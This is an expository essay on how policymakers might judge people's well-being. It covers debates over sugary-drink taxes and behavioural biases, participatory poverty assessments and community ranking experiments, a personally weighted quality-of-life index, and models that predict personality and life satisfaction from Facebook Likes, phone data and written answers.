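Buyers may snack more when they drink less cola. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that people lose weight by cutting down on sugary drinks, perhaps because they get the calories elsewhere. If each drink does a buyer $1 of harm and she replaces it with a snack that does $0.60, giving up the drink reduces the harm to her by only $0.40. She ignores 30% of that, so the right tax is $0.12 per drink.

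Two biases can also cancel out. Someone whose impatience makes her count only 0.7 of the harm, but who believes the harm is $1.40, will act as if it were $0.98 and hardly needs a tax. A health campaign that corrected her exaggerated belief but left her impatience alone would make her choices worse.

A tax might also weaken people's own efforts, though this is the most speculative item on Rizzo and Whitman's list. Suppose the buyer with the private rule drops it because she thinks a $0.10 tax is enough. She will now buy any drink worth more than $0.80 to her, and so will choose worse than she did before the tax. In a laboratory experiment with a similar result, psychologists offered students a test of their mental abilities late at night and promised half of them $20 for taking it. Only the unpaid students talked themselves into thinking that the test was important. But forming an opinion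 of a test is very different from buying drinks for years. Rizzo and Whitman also cite an experiment in which two weeks of practice improved people's self-control, but later attempts to repeat well-known experiments on willpower have often failed.

Self-correction is better established. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a worker who drinks away his pay and so starts walking home by a route that avoids the bar. Some of the rules people set themselves can look like failures of self-control. A dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends appears to give in every Saturday, when she is keeping to her plan.

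### Which choice is the mistake

The calculation also assumed that later harm should count in full, which needs defending. Suppose a man would rather have $100 in two years than $85 in one, but when the year has passed, he takes the $85 at once. He has been inconsistent, but he could become consistent by always being patient or by always being impatient. Rizzo and Whitman argue that nothing in his behaviour shows which he truly prefers.

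Behavioural economists usually side with the patient choice, partly because people tend to make it calmly and in advance. But a person may also know more when the time comes to choose. A dieter who promises to skip the tiramisu and then orders it may be weak-willed, or she may only now have seen how good it looks. Asking her afterwards might not help, because her answer could depend on when somebody asks. The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's guilt about indulging fades with time, while their regret about missed pleasures grows.

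If the cola buyer's considered view is that distant harm matters only 0.7 times as much as immediate harm, the right tax is zero. The buyer is more likely to hold that view about gaining a few pounds than about losing a foot to diabetes.

### Learning from better-placed choosers

Sunstein thinks policymakers can find out a good deal about people's true preferences by watching what they choose in favourable conditions. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, proposes looking at five kinds of chooser:

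- consistent choosers, who choose the same thing however someone presents the options
- informed choosers, who know the relevant facts
- active choosers, who have to decide and can't just leave things as they are
- unbiased choosers, who are free of errors such as present bias
- attentive choosers, who take in all the important features of each option.

Suppose some employees join a pension plan only when their employer enrols them automatically, while others make the same choice either way. If the two groups are otherwise alike, Sunstein would treat the consistent group's choices as a guide to what is good for the rest. Similarly, a researcher could compare the drinks dietitians buy with those bought by other people with the same income and tastes. If dietitians buy much less cola, the others may be making a mistake.

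Rizzo and Whitman answer that the groups usually aren't alike. People who understand pensions tend to earn more, and a badly paid worker who understood them perfectly might still need the money now. They also doubt that the automatic option is irrelevant, because employees may reasonably take it as advice. Requiring an active choice removes inertia but leaves people's other biases in place, and removing just one bias can make a choice worse. Everyone's attention is limited, so an analyst who dislikes an informed person's choice can always say she wasn't attentive enough.

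Sunstein mentioned that the groups might differ, but then asked readers to suppose that they didn't. A researcher could do better by matching people on income, health and taste, though someone who became a dietitian may always have liked cola much less than most people do.

Evidence about people's choices can be hard to interpret. For example, Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel told car buyers how much they could save on fuel, in terms such as trips to Hawaii, and tested them to make sure they had understood. The information had no significant effect on which cars they bought. Perhaps they cared more about legroom and acceleration, or perhaps they forgot the information or didn't trust it.

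Another study examined a 2012 case in which two manufacturers admitted overstating the fuel economy of some of their cars. For each extra dollar that drivers would have to spend on fuel, the cars' prices fell by only 15 to 38 cents. Sunstein takes this as a sign that buyers neglect running costs. The economist Robert Sugden replies in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioural economics?* that buyers also rely on their own experience and may never have believed the official ratings. In *'Come on, man!' On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) calls this an "explainawaytion", a word he takes from Rabin, and rightly says that somebody should test it. Researchers could survey buyers about what they expected to spend on fuel before and after the correction. If their expectations hardly changed, the small fall in prices wouldn't show that they neglect fuel costs.

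Sunstein has since moved from general policies towards individual advice. His article *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024) discusses AI systems that would help people choose products such as cars and appliances by making up for their biases and lack of information. He wants people to keep a good deal of freedom to choose, since they care about different things. He also warns that companies could use such systems to exploit their customers, and that the systems may be biased too.

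A choice engine could recommend cutting down to the impatient cola buyer but not to the one with a private rule, whereas a tax applies to both. The engine would therefore reduce the problem of variety among buyers, but it would still need some basis for distinguishing a lapse on Tuesday from a cola the buyer really wanted.

### Sugden's doubt about the inner chooser

Sugden thinks people may not have fixed preferences for a policymaker to discover. In his view, behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors, and think that removing the shell would reveal what the agent wants. He objects that psychologists explain choices by such things as attention and how the options are presented, and that their theories contain no inner agent with fixed preferences. Without such preferences, he argues, "bias" has no clear meaning.

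Several findings suggest that people's preferences shift with how options are presented, or framed. In a well-known experiment, students who had received a mug asked for more money to part with it than they would have paid to buy one. This evidence is weaker than it once seemed, because Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found little or no effect when they removed other possible causes, such as students' reluctance to hand back what looked like a gift. Employees likewise tend to stay with whatever pension arrangement their employer starts them on. A study of automatic enrolment found that more people joined but many kept the low starting rate, and the two effects on total savings roughly cancelled out. But employees may keep the starting rate partly because they take it as advice.

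Sunstein replies that nobody needs a theory of inner agents to recognise a mistake. If he buys an apple thinking it is an orange, or a car for a safety feature it doesn't have, he has made an error. This is a good answer for mistakes about facts, because the buyer would agree once he learned the truth. It is less convincing for choices that depend on framing. An employee may know everything about her pension and still save 3 per cent when the starting rate is 3 per cent and 6 per cent when it is 6. There may be no fact that would lead her to call one of these the mistake.

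Sunstein doesn't fully accept the approach he set out. He says he would put people's welfare ahead of their choices, even choices they make in good conditions. That avoids relying on an inner chooser, but he then needs another account of welfare.

### Deferring to what people value

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015) proposed a way for governments to promote well-being without deciding what it is. Under their approach, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, a government should defer to people's "personal welfare values", meaning what they value for their own lives, such as health, enjoyment or freedom from suffering. They think these values are more robust than the preferences people show when they shop. For example, a man who buys cola every day may still care a great deal about his health. They accept that people's values can be mistaken, but think experts can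 easily be wrong about well-being too.

Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that Haybron and Tiberius's proposal can't avoid theories of well-being. To apply it, an official has to separate what people value for themselves from what they value for others. If a widow wants to stay in her home partly because the woman downstairs would be lonely without her, it isn't obvious which kind of value this is. Haybron and Tiberius also say that people's values are rarely far wrong, but nobody can check this without some standard of what is good for people. The proposal would escape the objection if it covered only what every major theory recommends, but then any of those theories would give the same advice.

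Haybron and Tiberius argue that a policy meant to benefit people should be one that those people could accept from their own point of view. This gives policymakers a reason, based on respect, to defer to people's values even when those values may be mistaken, but it doesn't show that people know what is good for them.

Hersch himself suggests that policy should promote experiences that are of something real and that the person endorses. He takes these three requirements from the three main families of theories, one from each, and offers the combination as a useful compromise, not as the truth about well-being. Delphine's happy marriage wouldn't count, because her husband's love isn't real, and neither would Hillary's successes, because she never hears of them. The proposal is less helpful for deciding on the drinks tax. A cola drinker's pleasure is real and he may well endorse it, but the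 requirements don't determine how much it should count against diabetes in twenty years' time.

### Which gaps data could close

Rizzo and Whitman think that collecting more information won't solve the problem, because much of what a policymaker needs to know is local, tacit and always changing. This seems too pessimistic about several items on their list. Counteracting behaviour is probably the easiest to study. A government could introduce the tax in randomly chosen towns and compare residents' diets and weights with those in other towns. The same trial would show the combined effect of people's biases on their diet, even if nobody could separate one bias from another.

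Shopping records could reveal some private rules, including ones people follow without noticing. A loyalty card would show that somebody buys cola only on Saturdays, but not whether she is restraining herself or just shops then. Researchers could study the effects on self-control by tracking people's other habits, such as smoking and saving, for years. That would be slow and expensive, but the knowledge is obtainable in principle. Large samples could also show how much people vary, although a policymaker with only one tax to set could make limited use of this.

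The extent of a person's bias is the distance between what she does and what she truly prefers, so nobody can measure it without first deciding what her true preferences are. Data can help when she is mistaken about a fact, since a researcher can tell her the fact and see whether she changes her mind. It helps much less if she knows all the facts and is patient in the morning but impatient by the evening. More records would show in greater detail when she is patient, but not whether her patience or her impatience is the error.

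## Measures of well-being defined by the people measured

A policymaker who can't tell which of someone's choices is the mistake could ask people how they judge their own lives, then measure their well-being by that standard. Researchers have tried this with whole villages and with individual hospital patients.

### Chambers and the World Bank

The World Bank has mostly measured poverty by what households earn or consume. In the early 1990s it also began to sponsor participatory poverty assessments, in which poor people describe and analyse poverty for themselves. Robert Chambers, a rural development specialist at the University of Sussex, became the best-known advocate of the approach. *Poverty and livelihoods* (Chambers 1995) quotes a Bank official who wanted to use the assessments to find out who is poor, why they are poor and what would reduce their number. Chambers thought the assessments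 could also be used to ask who decides what poverty is.

An assessment in Zambia found facts officials could use. Parents had to pay school fees just when food was short and farm work was heavy. Rude staff kept people away from clinics. People valued mangoes because the trees fruit in the worst months of the year. None of this was tacit, since people said it when asked, and some of it was cheap to act on. The health ministry soon began a training programme for its staff.

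Chambers thinks income became the standard measure partly because it suits economists in capital cities, who can add it up and compare it between countries. As evidence against relying on it, he cites N. S. Jodha, who studied two villages in Rajasthan in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. Jodha asked villagers how they judged whether a household's position had changed, and they named 38 criteria. Thirty-six households had become more than 5 per cent poorer in real income per head, but on average they were better off by 37 of the 38 criteria. The share who could sell their crops only through a patron, a richer man they depended on, had fallen from 86 to 23 per cent. Women and children wore shoes regularly in 86 per cent of these households, up from none.

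Two villages are a small sample, and people asked about change may think first of things that have improved. But an income survey would not have recorded the escape from patrons. Chambers also cites Tony Beck, who asked 58 very poor people in West Bengal whether they valued food or self-respect more, and 49 chose self-respect. That is easy to tell a visitor, and what people do in a famine is better evidence of their priorities. Alex de Waal met a woman in Darfur who had mixed her millet seed with sand so that her hungry children wouldn't eat it before she could plant it.

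Chambers grants that outsiders know more about whatever is microscopic, large-scale or far away, but he calls poor people "the only experts on their life experiences and priorities". His examples show that outsiders guess these priorities badly but can learn them by asking, as the officials in Zambia did.

### How a village ranks its households

One of the main tools of these assessments is a ranking of households by the people who live among them. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, describe in detail how neighbourhoods in Indonesia did it:

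1. A facilitator goes from door to door inviting people to a meeting. On average, 45 per cent of households came.
2. Those present check a list of all the households in the neighbourhood.
3. They spend 15 minutes naming what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones.
4. The facilitator hangs a string from wall to wall, with one end for the most well-off and the other for the poorest, and takes out a stack of cards in random order, each with a household's name.
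5. He holds up two cards, asks which household is better off, and puts both on the string. He then asks where the third belongs in relation to the first two, and so on.
6. Once ten cards are up, he compares each new card with the middle one, then with one halfway along the side where it belongs, until it has a place.
7. He reads out the whole order, and people can correct it.

With 54 households, the average number, the last card needs about six comparisons. A meeting took an hour and 40 minutes.

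These villagers ranked households from richest to poorest. Elsewhere people rank them by well-being, often because they insist on it. Chambers reports that when facilitators asked about wealth, villagers repeatedly brought in other criteria, such as whether a family can bury its dead decently, has to put its children to work, or is "poor in people", meaning it has nobody to turn to.

### Voices of the Poor

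In 1999 the Bank organised a far larger exercise, officially called Consultations with the Poor but better known as Voices of the Poor, to prepare for its next report on world poverty. Deepa Narayan, who led it, also reviewed the assessments of the 1990s, and *Can Anyone Hear Us?* (Narayan, Patel and colleagues, 1999) drew on material from 47 countries. For the new fieldwork, local teams consulted about 20,000 people in more than 200 communities in 23 countries. In each country, teams visited between 8 and 18 communities and spent about five days in each one (Narayan, Chambers and colleagues, 1999, *Global Synthesis*). They held group discussions with poor men, poor women and sometimes young people, and interviewed individuals who had fallen into poverty, stayed in it or escaped. They asked what makes a good or bad life, what people's priorities were, how institutions treated them, and how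 relations between men and women had changed.

Narayan and her co-authors found that people everywhere described a good life in much the same way. They sorted the answers under five headings: enough material goods, physical well-being, security, freedom to choose and act, and good relations with others. Almost everywhere, people distinguished well-being from wealth, and most hoped for modest improvements. One person in Ecuador, for example, wanted each child to have a bed, a pair of shoes and a pair of trainers.

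The details varied more. In Ghana, people said that only those who give to charity could be in the highest category of well-being. In a Kyrgyz village, people disliked neighbours who had grown rich by selling vodka. Poor people in Egypt spoke of the shame of lacking the money to keep up social relations. Among 125 people who had fallen back into poverty, the most common trigger in Africa and Asia was the illness, injury or death of a close relative. In Latin America, eastern Europe and Central Asia, it was a loss of economic opportunities.

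An official could have written the five headings without leaving her office. They resemble the lists that philosophers have drawn up, which is some evidence that the constituents of well-being are fairly general. She would have found it harder to guess that a family might skip a wedding because it can't afford a present. That is knowledge of how a general good, getting on with others, depends on local custom.

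The people who devised the five headings partly created the agreement between countries, because almost any complaint fits under one of five headings this broad. The teams also chose communities because they were poor, not at random, so nobody can estimate from the results how common a view is in any country. Few of the very poorest took part, but other participants often described them, sometimes with pity and sometimes with disgust.

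### The experiment in Indonesia

Governments can also use rankings like the one with the string to decide who gets aid. Alatas and her co-authors tested this with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods, where chosen households received one payment of about $3. They randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods of choosing households.

In 209 neighbourhoods, officials used a formula called a proxy means test. They recorded 49 facts about every household, such as its type of roof, whether it owned a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. They had used earlier surveys to estimate how each fact was related to consumption per person, and they paid the households with the lowest predicted consumption. The formula accounted for about half of the variation in consumption (an R² of 0.48). In 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked the households, and those ranked lowest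 were paid. In the other 217, residents ranked the households, and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

Beforehand, a survey company had measured the consumption of nine households in each neighbourhood. Alatas and colleagues counted an error when a household living on less than about $2 a day per person got nothing, or when one above that line was paid. Each figure below for the ranking and the mixed method is the formula's result plus that method's estimated effect.

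| | Formula | Residents' ranking | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Correlation with consumption per head | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
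| Correlation with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula was slightly better at finding households with low consumption. Most of the residents' extra errors involved people close to the line, and the residents did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. In a simulation of a more generous programme, using the formula reduced the share of people in poverty from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and using the residents' ranking reduced it to 32.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

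The researchers considered several explanations for the residents' errors. Local leaders and their relatives were less likely to get money under the ranking than under the formula, so favouritism wasn't the cause. Tiredness may have mattered, because residents seemed to place the first cards more accurately than the last. Ignorance explains little, since people's private rankings of their neighbours contained information about consumption that was missing from the 49 facts.

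The main reason seems to be that residents had a different idea of poverty. Among households that consumed the same amount per head, they ranked widows' households about ten percentile points poorer. They ranked larger households as richer, presumably because a big family can share a stove and a roof. They also treated families with relatives among the local leaders as better off than their spending suggested, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad year.

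"Error" is therefore a misleading word for some of these cases. A neighbour may know exactly how much a widow spends on food and still think her poor, because she has nobody to earn money if she falls ill. The residents' ranking matched the households' ratings of themselves better than the formula did. But those ratings are an imperfect standard too, since someone who has learned to expect little may rate herself as better off than she is.

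The drop in complaints is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because people were just as satisfied when only a few local leaders had drawn it up as when everyone was invited to help. They may have been pleased mainly that somebody local had decided.

### How much neighbours know, and what phone records add

Later studies suggest that neighbours' knowledge is real but uneven. Several of the same researchers reported in *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information* (2016) that Indonesian villagers were better at judging the poverty of households socially close to them. In India, Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth (2022) asked owners of tiny businesses which of their peers would make the best use of a cash grant, and gave out grants at random. The average return was about 9 per cent a month, but for the third of owners whom their peers rated highest it was between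 24 and 30 per cent. Owners answered less honestly when they could influence who got the money, though simple incentives helped to correct this.

The preference for local decisions may not hold everywhere. In a similar comparison in Niger, Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer (2021) found that people slightly preferred formulas to selection by the community, and that some of those involved manipulated the community's choices.

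People's actions can also show what they know about their own position. *Targeting the poor*, a report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues on related work in Indonesia, compared the asset formula with self-targeting, in which households have to apply. Self-targeting reached poorer people and cost less to run. The government can learn something about a person's circumstances from her willingness to queue for a morning to apply for a small payment, even if she never describes them.

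During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send money to poor people but had no time for meetings or door-to-door surveys. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how it used phone records instead. The researchers surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers to estimate how poor they were, then trained a model to predict this from phone use, such as how often people made calls and used mobile money. They used the model to estimate the poverty of millions of other subscribers. This method left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it should have reached than the government's other options, which were to pay everyone in the poorest areas. But it would have left out 9 to 35 per cent more than targeting based on a full national register of households, which Togo didn't have.

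The model in Togo was trained to predict the researchers' measure of poverty. Nobody had asked the subscribers what they meant by poverty, so if a formula misses the widow whose neighbours consider her poor, this model probably would too. A government could instead train a model on neighbours' rankings or people's own ratings, but it would have to hold the meetings or ask the questions in at least some places, and repeat them as people's ideas of poverty changed.

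### Letting one person choose the scale

A village ranking uses the community's criteria, which may not be those of everyone who lives there. Around 1990, psychologists at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland designed a questionnaire in which each respondent supplies the contents, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL). Ciaran O'Boyle and colleagues (1992) used it with patients having a hip replaced.

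The interviewer asks the person which five areas of life matter most to her at the moment. The person scores each area from 0, the worst it could be, to 100, the best. She then weights the areas by dividing 100 per cent between them according to how much each matters. In a shorter version of the method, she does this by turning the segments of a coloured disc. Her index is the sum of the five scores, each multiplied by its weight.

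Suppose the widow had accepted the warm flat after all, and answered these questions before the move and a year later.

| Area she named | Weight | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend's company | 30% | 90 | 30 |
| Knowing people on the street | 25% | 80 | 40 |
| Seeing her daughter | 20% | 70 | 70 |
| A warm home | 15% | 20 | 90 |
| Money | 10% | 60 | 90 |

Her index after the move is

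0.30 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.10 × 90 = 55.5.

Her index was 70 before the move, so by her own weights she has lost a good deal. With equal weights, the index is 64 both before and after, so an officer who used them would conclude that the move had made no difference to her.

Weights matter so much in this example because the areas that improved are the ones she cares about least. In practice, weights often matter less. Rohrer and Schmukle found that people's ratings of importance didn't help predict their life satisfaction, though everyone in that survey rated the same ten areas. In the SEIQoL, much of the weighting happens at the first step, when the respondent leaves out everything except her top five areas.

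An index of this kind is hard to compare between people. If one woman scores 55.5 for her church, her garden and her three grandchildren, and someone else scores 55.5 for other things, nobody can say that the two are doing equally well. Comparing one person's scores over time can also mislead. Christian Neudert, Maria Wasner and Gian Domenico Borasio (2004) used the SEIQoL with people who had motor neurone disease, which causes gradual paralysis, and found no correlation between their scores and their physical abilities. Some patients may have discovered that their families mattered more to them than walking did, while others may have stopped judging themselves by things they could no longer do, and the index would be the same in either case.

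### Who speaks, who edits and what can be compared

Critics of group methods say that confident people dominate the discussion. The Indonesian researchers tested this more carefully than most. They held some meetings in the daytime, which raised the share of households represented by women by about ten percentage points, and limited others to a few leaders. Neither change noticeably affected the rankings. Facilitators said that a few people dominated the conversation in 15 per cent of meetings. These results suggest that groups can judge which households are poor without a few people distorting the outcome much. But ranking whole households can't show that a wife is worse off than her husband, and people may defer to others more when the subject is how to live.

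People may also say what they think a donor wants to hear, or what the donor's questions lead them to say. Cornwall and Fujita's *Ventriloquising 'the Poor'?* (2012) compared quotations in the Bank's publications with the original reports from Latin America. The Bank's guide told facilitators to let groups choose their own criteria for judging institutions, but to suggest trust and having a say in decisions if a group hadn't mentioned them. One of the Bank's best-known findings from these groups was that poor people trust their own institutions more than the state's.

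Cornwall also found that the editors had left out part of what some groups said. The Bank quoted a women's group in La Matanza, Argentina, complaining that local government did nothing, but left out the group's statement that government was the place to turn for support as a last resort. The national report for Brazil noted that people ranked many government institutions highly for helping in a crisis. The Bank attributed a remark from a discussion on Isla Talavera to a "group of poor women", though the participants had refused to call themselves poor. Cornwall thinks the editing made poor people seem to endorse the Bank's own preference for a smaller state.

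The Bank's researchers have a partial defence. Under the guide, facilitators were supposed to note which criteria they had introduced themselves. Narayan and colleagues admit that their own values influenced their selection, and they mention in their draft that people rated some government programmes as important even when officials treated them badly. Cornwall could check the quotations only because the field teams had written full reports. Her examples come from one region and concern government more than well-being.

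But her main point still holds, and it bears on whether planners can obtain local knowledge. The women in La Matanza had put their view of the government into words, and a local team had written it down, but half of it never reached readers of the Bank's book. Better questions wouldn't have prevented that, but publishing the site reports alongside the book, or letting the women check how the editors had used their words, might have.

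The third common complaint is that local measures can't be compared between places. A ranking shows who is poorest on one street, but not whether that street is poorer than the next. In Indonesia the government had to decide beforehand how many households to pay in each neighbourhood. Alatas and her colleagues calculate that if it had instead used the formula to compare households everywhere, the formula's advantage over the ranking would have grown from three percentage points to six. A government can reduce the problem by using ordinary statistics to divide money between places and local rankings to divide it within them. It would still need some common standard to compare places, and people in those that got less money might not accept it.

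### Measures that researchers and poor people make together

Some recent projects involve poor people in designing the measure and interpreting the answers, which might prevent the kind of editing that Cornwall describes. *Realising poverty in all its dimensions* (Bray et al., 2020) describes a study of what poverty consists of in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement, and researchers at the University of Oxford led the study, and more than a thousand people took part. People with experience of poverty, people who worked with them, and academics first met in separate groups, so that the poorer participants could form a view before they had to argue with professionals. The groups then compared their conclusions and tried to agree.

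They arrived at nine dimensions. Three are familiar from surveys: lack of decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation. Three concern how others treat poor people: mistreatment by institutions, mistreatment by society, and a failure to recognise what they contribute. The last three are disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; and struggle and resistance.

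People in Tanzania and France accepted the same list, which partly answers the complaint about comparability. The list also overlaps with what the Bank heard in 1999 about humiliation and powerlessness, although a different organisation ran the study in a different way. But ATD Fourth World has campaigned for decades for the dignity of poor people, and its own concerns may have influenced what participants emphasised. Agreement on nine headings also doesn't settle how much each should count or how to quantify being treated with contempt.

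Anna Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian (2022) give a philosophical argument for this way of working in *Democratising measurement*. They argue that well-being is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so that calling a life thriving also praises it. Anyone who designs a measure of well-being therefore has to make value judgments, and scientists have no special authority to make them for everybody else. Alexandrova and Fabian think that when public policy depends on the measure, the people it affects should share in these judgments, rather than scientists making them alone or defining well-being as a technical term that ignores its ordinary meaning. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, whose clients and staff worked with them on an account of what it means to thrive.

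A critic could say that letting people help define a measure of their own well-being makes it legitimate without making it accurate. If an objective-list theory is true, they can agree on the wrong list. Alexandrova and Fabian could fairly reply that economists can do so too, and that people who have lived with debt will at least notice when a question makes no sense. The argument from legitimacy would hold even if they noticed nothing, but the argument from knowledge depends on whether the clients contributed something that the researchers couldn't have worked out alone.

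### Talk and tacit knowledge

All these methods except self-targeting rely on what people say. If some knowledge of what makes a life good is tacit, a group discussion might help people put it into words, or it might lead them to say something other than what they know.

Group discussion could help people say what matters to them, but it could also distort what they say. Much of what people leave unsaid is what Collins calls relational, meaning they could state it but haven't. A tenant who hears somebody else say that she worries about lying on the floor all night after a fall may realise at once that she has the same worry. But the students who wrote down why they liked a poster seem to have persuaded themselves of the reasons that were easiest to give, and in a group the easiest reasons are often the ones other people have just given. On Isla Talavera, facilitators and participants eventually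 settled on the phrase "deficient quality of life" in place of "poverty", and the discussion barely started.

The Indonesian experiment provides some evidence about which effect is stronger. Weeks before the meetings, interviewers had asked people separately to rank some of their neighbours. The rankings from the meetings correlated at about 0.75 with the average of these private ones, so spending 15 minutes listing criteria and then arguing over the cards don't seem to have replaced what people already thought. One reason may be that the facilitator only asked which of two households was better off. Residents didn't have to explain their answers, so they could draw on impressions they would have struggled to describe. But most of the neighbourhood shared this knowledge about other people, and an average of private rankings would hide anything that only one person knew.

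The original version of the SEIQoL similarly avoids asking for reasons. The respondent still names her five areas, but she doesn't state any weights. Instead, she rates about 30 imaginary lives in which the five areas go well or badly in different combinations, and a statistician estimates how much each area affected her ratings. If 10 extra points for company raise her rating of a life by 4 points, and 10 extra points for warmth raise it by 2, company has twice the weight, even if she has never thought of it as twice as important. The method misses any area she didn't think to name. Also, someone rating 30 imaginary lives in one sitting may fall back on a simple rule that she wouldn't use to judge her own life.

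A reason that comes out of a discussion can be tested against the choices it should explain. Suppose the widow says after a tenants' meeting that she won't move because nobody across town would notice if she fell. The officer could offer her a flat in a building where a warden knocks every morning. If she still isn't interested, she probably picked up the reason at the meeting, and the officer hasn't yet learned why she wants to stay.

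## What digital footprints reveal about personality, mood and life satisfaction

The housing officer could also try to learn about his tenants without asking them anything, by using their digital footprints, the records people leave when they use phones, other devices and websites. Togo's government used such records to estimate who was poor. Psychologists have used them to estimate personality, mood and life satisfaction, which people usually have to report themselves.

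### How a model learns from Likes

A well-known early attempt used Facebook Likes, the clicks with which people show that they approve of a page, a song or a joke. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Likes through a Facebook app. Many had also taken psychological tests. The method had five steps:

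1. The researchers drew up a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the volunteer had clicked it and 0 if not.
2. They condensed each row into 100 numbers, or features, which capture the main patterns in the Likes.
3. They chose a target to predict, such as a volunteer's extraversion score on a 20-question personality test.
4. They divided the volunteers into ten groups. Using nine of them, they found the formula that best turned features into scores, and then applied it to the tenth. They repeated this until each group had served as the tenth.
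5. They calculated the correlation between the predicted scores and the actual ones.

The fourth step guards against formulas that fit by luck. With enough features, a researcher can find a pattern that matches the scores of a few hundred people but fails on everyone else. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) reviewed 23 studies that predicted personality from Facebook data. One of them, by Wald and colleagues (2012), reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.77 for 537 people but did not test its formula on new people. Large studies that included such a test mostly found correlations between 0.2 and 0.45, and the average across all 23 studies was 0.34.

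A correlation, *r*, is 1 when predictions rise exactly in line with the real scores and 0 when the two have no linear relation. It is easier to grasp as a ranking. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that a model puts two random people in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians. Kosinski and colleagues predicted age with a correlation of 0.75, which ranks about 77 per cent of pairs correctly. For extraversion the correlation was 0.40, or 63 per cent of pairs. For life satisfaction it was only 0.17, or 55 per cent, when tossing a coin would get 50.

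Predicting one person's score is harder than ranking two people. At *r* = 0.40, the model's typical error is only 8 per cent smaller than the error from giving everybody the average score (1 − √(1 − 0.40²)).

Kosinski and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction was hard to predict because people's answers vary with their mood on the day, while their Likes build up over a long time. Some Likes predicted traits they have no obvious connection to. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A formula can therefore use evidence that nobody has put into words, but it doesn't explain that evidence.

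### Computers against friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared how well models of this kind and Facebook friends judged the personalities of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality test. The model's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. Given two volunteers, the model would correctly identify which one scored higher on a trait about 69 per cent of the time, and the friends 66 per cent. Live Science's *Are Computers Better Judges of Personality Than Friends?* reports that the model needed 150 Likes to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, and according to the University of Cambridge, only a spouse rivalled the computer.

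The friends were competing to predict the volunteers' self-reports. If a man overestimates his own kindness and his friend sees this, the friend's rating counts as the less accurate one. Scoring by self-reports is therefore unfair to friends on traits such as intelligence, which Vazire found friends judge better than the person does.

Phone data give similar results. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, used records such as location, calls and music, and got a median correlation of 0.37 for broad personality traits. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* tried to predict 42 life outcomes for 752 people in Germany. Models using phone behaviour did better than a personality questionnaire for 10 per cent of these outcomes and about as well for half. They were most useful for outcomes that leave visible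 traces, such as substance abuse and social and economic status, while the questionnaire was better for well-being.

Marengo and Montag conclude that predictions from Facebook are too inaccurate for assessing individuals but may be useful for groups. The same seems true for the housing office. A model that ranks 61 per cent of pairs correctly could help the office compare two estates with a thousand tenants each, but its predictions would be a poor reason to visit one tenant rather than another.

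### Reading what people write

Models are much more accurate when people write directly about what researchers want to measure. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, participants described in their own words how satisfied they were with their lives and how much autonomy they had, then filled in questionnaires on both. GPT-4 estimated their questionnaire scores from their descriptions. Kjell and colleagues (2022) report in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* that such estimates can approach the theoretical upper limit of accuracy. The limit exists because people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently each time, and no model can predict those random differences.

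People's words are less revealing when they answer a different question. In *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, Hobbs and Ong (2023) used a national American survey that asked "What do you do to make life go well?" They trained models to estimate people's questionnaire scores from their written answers.

| What the model used | What it estimated | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
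|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes | Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 55% |
| Answers about making life go well | Life satisfaction | 0.33 | 61% |
| Answers about autonomy | Autonomy | 0.49 | 66% |
| Answers about satisfaction | Life satisfaction | 0.75 | 77% |

The highest figure is less impressive because the participants had already told the researchers how satisfied they were, and GPT-4 only had to turn their sentences into a number. This could be very useful to an office that prefers conversations to forms, but only if tenants know how satisfied they are and are willing to say so. The figure for autonomy may be lower because people described it in more varied ways. People who were satisfied with their lives tended to mention pleasant feelings and other people, while those writing about autonomy shared less vocabulary.

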